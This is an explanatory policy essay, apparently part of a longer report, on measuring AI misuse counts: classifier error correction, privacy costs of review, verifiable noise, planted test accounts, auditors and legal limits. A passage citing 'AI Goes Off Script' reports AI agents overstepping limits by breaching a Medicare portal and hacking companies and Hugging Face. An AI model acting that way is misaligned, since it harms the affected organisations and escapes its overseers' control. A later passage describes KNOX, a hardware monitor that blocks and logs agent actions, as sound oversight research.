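Developers publish many scores for how their models behave, but few can be used to correct a misuse count. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a score of 0.933 for one set of self-harm tests. This measures how often the model's replies were acceptable, not how often a classifier recognised someone in distress. OpenAI also chose difficult cases and says the error rates don't represent normal use.

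Anthropic has described a classifier that shows Claude.ai users a banner with crisis resources, but does not give the classifier's error rate in normal use. The classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as people who may be in danger. That is sensible for a banner, which a novelist can ignore, but if Anthropic used the same classifier to count people in crisis, the count would wrongly include people writing fiction.

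Accuracy can vary widely between categories of misuse. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used keyword lists to find abusive messages to chatbots, then checked samples of the results. Precision, the share of flagged messages that belonged in the category, ranged from 82.4% in the best category to 1.3% for hate. Keyword lists are cruder than the classifiers that large developers use, but the range shows why a regulator would learn very little from a single accuracy figure for all kinds of misuse.

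Error rates, like definitions, may not carry over from one company to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that error rates measured once can be reused for other models only if the classifier makes mistakes equally often on all of them. A company whose users are mostly programmers would probably get different false alarms than one whose users mostly want companionship.

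### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to measure a classifier's errors is to have people label a random sample of accounts without seeing the classifier's labels, and then compare the two. Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for how much uncertainty remains after the correction:

Var(θ) ≈ [Var(p) + θ²Var(r) + (1 − θ)²Var(f)]/(r − f)²

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. With θ at 0.0001, the formula multiplies the variance of the recall by one hundred-millionth, but it multiplies the variance of the false-positive rate by almost one. The developer therefore has to measure the false-positive rate extremely well, which means reviewing a very large number of harmless accounts:

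| Harmless accounts reviewed | Typical error in the corrected count of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 million | 4,000 |
| 16 million | 1,000 |

A developer could estimate how many flagged accounts are fraudulent by having people review a random sample of them. This would be far cheaper than having people read all 16 million accounts, which no developer is going to do. If reviewers checked 2,000 of the 107,990 flagged accounts, they would find about 148 fraudulent ones, or 7.4%. That implies about 8,000 fraudulent accounts among all those flagged, with a typical error of about 630. The method would still work if the false-positive rate were unexpectedly 0.12%. Reviewers would then find about 125 fraudulent accounts in a sample of 2,000 from the 127,988 flagged, which again implies a total of about 8,000.

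That leaves the 2,000 accounts the classifier missed, about one in every 50,000 of the almost 100 million unflagged accounts. If reviewers checked 50,000 unflagged accounts and found no fraud, there could still be up to about 6,000 cases among the rest. To estimate the number of missed cases to within about 500, they would have to check around 800,000 accounts.

Rafe and Das (2026) used a similar two-stage method in *Counting the Uncounted* to count Texas road crashes in which police recorded that someone involved was pregnant. A text search selected 6,840 of about five million police reports, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also read about 500,000 of the remaining reports to estimate how many cases the search had missed. People checked a sample of the model's answers. The corrected total was 5,467, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

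That range is impressively narrow for something found in about one report in 900. Fraud would probably be harder to count as precisely, because fraudsters have good reason to hide what a message is for, whereas police officers who notice a pregnancy usually write it down. The fraud accounts that the classifier missed are also much rarer, at one in 50,000. If the developer searched for them with a better model, even a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce five false alarms for every real case.

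Human reviewers make mistakes too. Pinterest compared single reviewers with a majority vote of three, using experts' labels as the standard. The majority vote scored about 3 percentage points higher on a measure that combines precision and recall. In the fraud example, if reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless accounts they saw, the estimate would be about 1,000 too high.

### What the review costs in privacy

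Of the 2,000 flagged accounts in the review, about 1,850 would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. Strangers would read their conversations, and differential privacy would not prevent this, because it limits only what the published numbers reveal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the small group at OpenAI that reads ChatGPT messages, including one member who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

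Reviewing unflagged accounts would be harder to justify, since nearly everyone in the sample would be innocent and the developer would have no reason to suspect them. A developer could limit the intrusion by showing reviewers only a few conversations from each account, with names removed. But reviewers might then miss fraud that becomes obvious only over several weeks.

Asking users for permission avoids the intrusion but biases the sample. Anthropic, for example, uses conversations that users shared through its feedback button to test how Claude responds to people in distress. A fraudster is unlikely to share a conversation about fraud, so such a sample couldn't show how much fraud the classifier misses.

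Outsiders can also test a system without reading anyone's conversations, by opening accounts and pretending to be users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes a test of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. If ChatGPT sent alerts in at least 22% of such cases, twelve failures in a row would happen no more than 5% of the time.

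That calculation assumes the alerts were switched on. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the test, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing when it activated alerts for each test account. The test would still measure the whole alert system, not just the classifier. Testers following a script may also be easier or harder to recognise than real teenagers.

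If the developer publishes the results of a review, it should add noise to those as well. The noise would hardly affect their accuracy, because an error of one or two in the 148 confirmed cases is much smaller than the variation from choosing a different 2,000 accounts.

### Misuse that developers can't see

Correcting for the classifier's errors doesn't account for misuse outside the developer's service. The W3C system similarly can't connect an ad seen on a phone with a purchase made on a laptop. A developer's misuse count leaves out people who run open-weight (freely downloadable) models on their own computers. If another 5,000 people committed the same fraud that way, the developer's corrected count would still be 10,000, with the same margin of error. A total from several developers would also leave out misuse at companies outside the regulator's authority.

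The Texas study shows how large such a gap can be. Rafe and Das used the state's birth records to estimate how many pregnant drivers would be in crashes, and police reports mentioned only about 3% of that number. The corrected total is probably a very accurate count of the pregnancies that officers wrote down, but it understates the number of pregnant people in crashes by a factor of more than thirty.

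No one has records of AI-assisted fraud as complete as birth records. Surveys can fill part of the gap because they can cover every AI product a person uses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) combines surveys with databases of reported incidents to estimate how often chatbots encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. One survey it cites found that 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Few people would admit in a survey to committing fraud. Many would say whether they had lost money to it, but they often wouldn't know whether the person who cheated them had used AI.

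## Where the threat models differ

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they know and what they want. Engineers choose protections to fit the threat model, so a defence that works against one attacker can be useless against another. Privacy-preserving ad measurement protects shoppers from the companies that receive the totals. Adding noise to a misuse count protects users from the regulator, but the developer can usually read everything they typed and may prefer to underreport misuse.

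| | Ad measurement | AI misuse count |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts for the user | The browser | Nobody, unless the law appoints someone |
| Who might learn too much | The shop or ad company that receives the totals | The regulator and later readers, plus anyone who gets the stored conversations |
| What they already know | What people do on their own sites | The developer knows every conversation; the regulator knows its own files |
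| Who has reason to cheat | Sites that want credit for sales | The developer, and some of its users |
| What the recipient can check the total against | Its own sales | Nothing comparable |
| Who would opt out | People who dislike ad measurement | Offenders above all |

### What each party already knows

A browser acts for the person who uses it. W3C assumes that a shop, or several sites that recognise the same visitor, may try to learn more than the totals.

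Ghazi and colleagues assume that a shop already knows what happens on its own pages, so the browser doesn't protect that activity from the shop. A chatbot conversation takes place entirely on the AI developer's own service, so the same rule would give it no protection from that developer.

The noise protects users from the regulator and from anyone who reads the figure later, such as a journalist or an employer. This protection holds even if the regulator already has a police file on every other account in the count.

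Users can't do much to protect themselves from the developer. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of AI models offered as cloud services. It counts the provider as a possible attacker, because the provider sees every prompt and answer and could misreport how much a customer used. The review found that the cryptographic and hardware protections against the provider all require the provider's cooperation. Someone who wants more privacy from advertisers can switch browsers, but they can't add these protections to a company's chatbot themselves. They could run an open-weight model at home, but then their use wouldn't be counted.

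### Breaches, court orders and police requests

A hacker could still steal every conversation behind a fraud count that a developer publishes with an ε of 0.01. The noise added to the count also doesn't protect those conversations from a court order in a lawsuit or a police request for one user's messages.

American law gives the police several ways to get those messages. De Mello Barreto explains that companies may disclose communications in response to proper legal process, such as a warrant. They may also do so if they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI listed 146 requests for account content for the first half of 2026, and adding noise to a published count would not have changed the answer to any of them.

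The W3C design leaves less data for a hacker or the police to take. The browser matches ads with purchases on the device and sends out only information about the matches. W3C contrasts this with designs that send records of all ads and purchases to the aggregation service, where a breach could reveal much more. Browsers must also let people delete the stored ad records. The shop still has its own sales records, but the system doesn't create a central archive of who saw which ad.

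Counting misuse could make a breach more harmful. A developer has to keep conversations for longer to compare old and new definitions of misuse. It may also create a table of accounts labelled "fraud" or "self-harm", which a blackmailer could use without searching through the conversations. The police could also ask for everyone with a certain label instead of naming a suspect.

The developer could delete the labels as soon as it had added them up, but then nobody could check the total. Keeping them for perhaps 90 days, separately from users' names, would give an auditor time to examine them. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a court could order the developer to keep data it had planned to delete.

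### How a developer could lower its count

Companies already have a lot of discretion over how they report bad news. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI also reported to the EU's AI Office that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

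These cases concern what AI agents did, not what users did with them, and a late report is different from a false number. There is no public evidence that a developer has falsified a misuse count. But a high count could bring hostile headlines, lawsuits or new rules, so a regulator should plan for the possibility. (Some developers might prefer a high count, to show how much their safeguards catch.)

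Suppose 10,000 accounts use a developer's model for fraud. The developer could count only accounts whose users openly say they plan to defraud someone, which might leave 500. It could also exclude a product where fraud is common from the count.

Weakening the classifier would be harder to notice. Many classifiers give each account a score and flag those above a cut-off. Suppose the classifier has a recall of 80% and staff remove all the false alarms. The developer finds 8,000 fraud accounts and divides by 0.8 to estimate a total of 10,000. If it raises the cut-off until recall falls to 40%, but still claims 80%, it finds 4,000 accounts and reports 5,000.

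The developer couldn't plausibly blame the noise for a gap that large. With an ε of 1 and one event per account, noise lowers a count by 10 or more about once in 30,000 reports. The excuse is more believable for rare categories. If five accounts ask for help with a weapon and ε is 0.25, there is about a one in six chance that noise alone brings the published count to zero or below.

An auditor who could see the true counts would notice if the published ones were too often lower, because correctly generated noise raises counts as often as it lowers them. With an ε of 1, the chance that it would lower eight out of eight counts is about one in 37,000.

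### Proving that the noise is random

A developer could also draw the noise many times and publish the lowest result. Verifiable differential privacy is a set of cryptographic methods for preventing this. The developer and the regulator can choose the noise together, so that neither controls it and only the developer learns it. If the regulator learned the noise, it could subtract it from the published result and recover the true figure.

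A clock with 12 hours is enough to show how this could work for the small-town count. The developer and the regulator agree on what each hour means:

| Hour | Noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 |
| 5 or 6 | +1 |
| 7 or 8 | −1 |
| 9 | +2 |
| 10 | −2 |
| 11 | +3 or more, with another draw to decide |
| 12 | −3 or less, with another draw to decide |

If every hour is equally likely, this gives the same probabilities as in the original example. The developer and the regulator then take four steps:

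1. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the true count, 41, and to a secret random hour, say 9. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The regulator can't read what is inside, and the developer can't change it.
2. The regulator announces its own random hour, say 8.
3. The developer adds the two. Eight hours after 9 is 5 on the clock, so the noise is +1 and the published count is 42.
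4. The developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that 42 follows from the two sealed numbers and the regulator's 8.

The regulator doesn't know the developer's secret hour, so it can't work out the noise. The developer chose that hour before it heard the regulator's, so it couldn't steer the result. The developer could still claim a technical fault and ask to start again whenever it disliked the result, so the rules would have to limit restarts.

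The proof would have worked just as well if the developer had put 20 in the envelope, so it doesn't show that 41 was the true count. The method stops the developer from drawing the noise repeatedly and reporting the lowest result. For a common category such as fraud, that is one of the least useful ways to cheat. With an ε of 1, the lowest of 100 noisy counts is typically only about 4 below the true count, whereas a weaker classifier could hide thousands of accounts.

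### Fixing the definition and recording the software

A regulator could prevent some cheating by writing the definitions itself and setting the exact question for the classifier, the products to include, the contribution cap and ε. The developer could then no longer narrow "fraud" to people who admit to it. But the developer would still have to apply the definition to each conversation, and it could instruct its classifier to treat every unclear case as legitimate use.

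Protected hardware can show which classifier the developer ran. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extends this idea to a permanent record of an AI agent's actions. It describes a system for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled environments where companies test AI systems before release. For each user request, the system lists what the agent may do. A monitor inside the hardware checks every action against the list, blocks anything else, and records each action and decision in a log that nobody can alter without detection. Several regulators can check the same signed record without trusting each other or the company. In tests on Intel and NVIDIA hardware, producing this evidence added less than 1% to the running time.

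A log similar to KNOX's could count misuse, though KNOX itself doesn't. For each batch of conversations, it could record the classifier's fingerprint, the cut-off, the number of conversations examined and the number flagged. If a developer switched to a weaker classifier in March and the count fell, the regulator could see that the fingerprint changed that month and ask the developer to explain the fall.

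Duddu and colleagues trust the chip makers and exclude attacks that require physical access to the machine. A developer may own the building where the machines run, so a regulator that suspects the developer would have to take those attacks seriously. The log also can't list conversations that the developer never put into the hardware. The regulator could compare the number examined with other figures that the developer has reason to get right, such as its bills to customers. For example, a company that tells investors it has 800 million users would have trouble explaining a misuse count based on 400 million.

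### Planted accounts

Regulators could also have testers open accounts, behave as fraudsters would, and check whether the developer counts those accounts. The published total wouldn't show this, because nobody outside the company knows what it would have been without the testers. Regulators would have to ask about each account, and the developer could say which ones it had flagged without exposing a real user, because the accounts belong to the testers.

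The developer should commit to its full list of flagged accounts, in the same kind of sealed envelope, before it learns which accounts were tests. Otherwise it could add the test accounts to the list afterwards. If it claims a recall of 80% and the testers planted 100 accounts, it should have flagged between about 72 and 88 of them. If it flagged only 60, either the claim is false or the test accounts were unusually hard to recognise. Ten test accounts would be too few, because an honest developer with a recall of 80% would flag six or fewer about one time in eight.

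A developer might argue that the tests were unrealistic, as OpenAI did when testers got no alerts from ChatGPT's parental controls. New accounts that follow a script may look different from a real fraudster's account. A dishonest developer could also learn to recognise test accounts and handle only those carefully. Testers would therefore need varied accounts, some of them months old, that mix ordinary conversations with fraudulent ones.

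Planted accounts are much less useful for measuring false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless account in 1,000, testers would have to create thousands of harmless accounts, posing as users such as novelists and bank trainers, to estimate the rate. They would also need legal permission for some tests, and asking a model for real help with a weapon could be dangerous.

### Outside auditors

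An outside auditor could examine the parts of the count that software can't prove. The auditor could compare the definition with the classifier's instructions, look for unexplained changes in the cut-off, and review a random sample of accounts, including unflagged ones. This would require access to real conversations, so it would intrude on users' privacy as much as any other human review.

Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from 4 December, they are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The deadline is part of carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

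*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that the Accord asks for. A company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that unexpectedly break into computer systems.

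Misuse counts don't appear among these commitments or the December deadlines. An auditor might still test a misuse classifier, such as one that blocks requests about biological weapons, because it controls a risk that the Accord covers. The test would show whether the classifier works, but not whether the developer had counted the people who tried to get past it.

The commitments are also voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies are due to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

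Some of the sharpest criticism of the Accord comes from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in it and asks who will audit the auditors. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both auditors work for companies that sell audits and could gain from such rules. But the problem they describe is real, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

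Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially. It has started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. An auditor with that much access could check a misuse count properly, though METR's task is to assess the models' risks. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology worries more broadly in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

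Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A misuse count should be easier to audit than a model's hidden abilities, since much of the work is checking and counting labels, but the auditor would have to repeat that work whenever the classifier changed.

### Users who manipulate the count

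Users can distort a count even if the developer is honest. Advertising has long had a similar problem. A website can claim credit for sales by recording ads that nobody saw, so that the shop thinks its money was well spent there. The W3C system makes this fraud harder to detect because the record of each ad stays on the person's device, where the ad company's fraud detection can't examine it. The shop can ignore ads from websites it doesn't trust, but a website it does trust can mix false records with real ones. The shop can also leave out reports on purchases that look fake.

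People who misuse AI could spread their activity over more accounts, which could raise or lower the count depending on how the classifier works. Suppose the parcel scammers commit the same amount of fraud but spread their 150 conversations over 150 accounts instead of 20. The count rises from 20 to 150 if one suspicious conversation is enough to flag an account, but falls to zero if the classifier requires several.

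Someone could also flood a category with fake cases, perhaps to embarrass a company or to make a real campaign harder to find. A contribution cap stops one account from adding thousands of events, but it doesn't limit the number of accounts. With a cap of one event per account, a person who opened 5,000 accounts and asked for a scam message on each would raise a count of 10,000 to 15,000.

The developer is better placed than a shop to detect fake accounts, because it can look for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or identical prompts. The access that lets it do this also makes it a threat to users' privacy. If the developer is allowed to remove fake accounts from its count, it has another way to lower that count, so it should also report how many it removed and let an auditor check a sample.

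### Opting out

The W3C draft requires browsers to let people turn off ad measurement. A website can't tell who has done so, because it still gets an encrypted report. W3C wants to prevent websites from treating these people worse.

Shops can tolerate opt-outs if they are spread fairly evenly. If 10% of customers opted out in the earlier example, the blog's count would fall from 300 purchases to about 270, and the news site's from 40 to about 36. The shop would still know where to advertise.

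In a misuse count, the people misusing the AI would have the strongest reason to opt out. If 90% of the 10,000 fraudsters did so, the count would fall to 1,000. The regulator couldn't correct for this without knowing how many of the people who opted out were fraudsters, which is the number it was trying to find. If fraudsters learned about the opt-out gradually, the count would fall every quarter and fraud would appear to be declining.

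An opt-out would also do little for honest users. The developer's safety systems would still read their conversations, and the noise already limits what the published total reveals about them. Deleting their conversations sooner would protect them more. A browser hides the user's choice from websites, but the developer would have a list of everyone who opted out, which the police might want to see.

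Some people may object to a compulsory count on principle, even if it reveals almost nothing about them. W3C recognises a similar objection to ad measurement, so it requires an opt-out. It also argues that browsers should include everyone by default, because larger groups give more representative statistics in which noise matters less. That argument applies to misuse counts too, but the case for letting people opt out is weaker when opting out would make the statistic meaningless.

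### Patterns or people

People who want governments to know more about AI misuse disagree about what the information is for. Stein et al. and CDT want statistics, while the NYU proposal calls for referrals of dangerous people. De Mello Barreto notes that someone banned by one company can move to another company's model, and sees a need for central reporting that would warn other developers. Aggregate statistics can't provide that warning because they don't identify individuals.

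Differential privacy prevents identification by design. Suppose one user in 10,000 commits fraud and the regulator picks a user at random. With an ε of 1, the published count could raise the probability that this user is among those counted from 0.01% to at most about 0.027%, which is too low for any judge to issue a warrant. A system that could identify the fraudster would, by definition, have failed to protect the privacy of the accounts in the count.

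Supporters of identification can point out that a count has never stopped an attack. Those who favor statistics can respond that classifiers flag innocent people. In the earlier example, sending the police every account flagged for fraud would expose roughly 100,000 of them. Staff could review every flagged case first in a rare category such as biological weapons, but few companies could do so for fraud.

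In the United States, part of the dispute is constitutional. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but under rulings from the 1970s people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Later courts have narrowed this rule, as De Mello Barreto explains. In 2010 a federal appeals court gave emails more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to the location records that phone companies hold.

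After *Carpenter*, courts consider how revealing the data is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether the company collects it automatically from people who can't avoid it. Huge numbers of people have conversations with AI, and these can be more intimate than location records. The third factor is weaker, because people choose to type their questions. De Mello Barreto expects this factor to grow stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary work software.

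Courts have upheld the duty to report child sexual abuse material partly because the law doesn't require companies to search for it. One appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". This distinction could complicate a compulsory misuse count. To get comparable figures, a regulator would want every developer to run the same classifier on all its conversations, which looks a lot like a mandated search. Asking only for misuse that developers had already found would be legally safer, but a developer that never looked could truthfully report zero.

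A government could argue that it receives only a noisy total, from which it can learn almost nothing about any one person. An opponent could reply that the search takes place when the software reads the conversation, whatever the government receives afterwards. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

De Mello Barreto nevertheless makes a case for limited oversight. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring banks to keep transaction records. The law covered specific categories, served a clear law-enforcement purpose and gave the government no direct access without legal process. For AI, he suggests further safeguards. Automated systems would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. Legislation could ban bulk transfers of unflagged conversations, set deadlines for deletion and stop the police from using the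 data for other purposes. Independent boards could watch for gradual widening of the rules, and users could sue over improper access. A count limited to weapons and attacks on infrastructure would fit this approach much better than one that also covered scams and self-harm.

The limit on other uses would be especially important for a misuse count. If a regulator asked the shoe shop which customers had seen its ad on the blog, the shop would have no list to hand over, because the ad system doesn't give it one. But if the regulator saw 31 accounts in a developer's weapons category and asked for the names, the developer could look them up. Only the law could stop the regulator from asking, or let the developer refuse.
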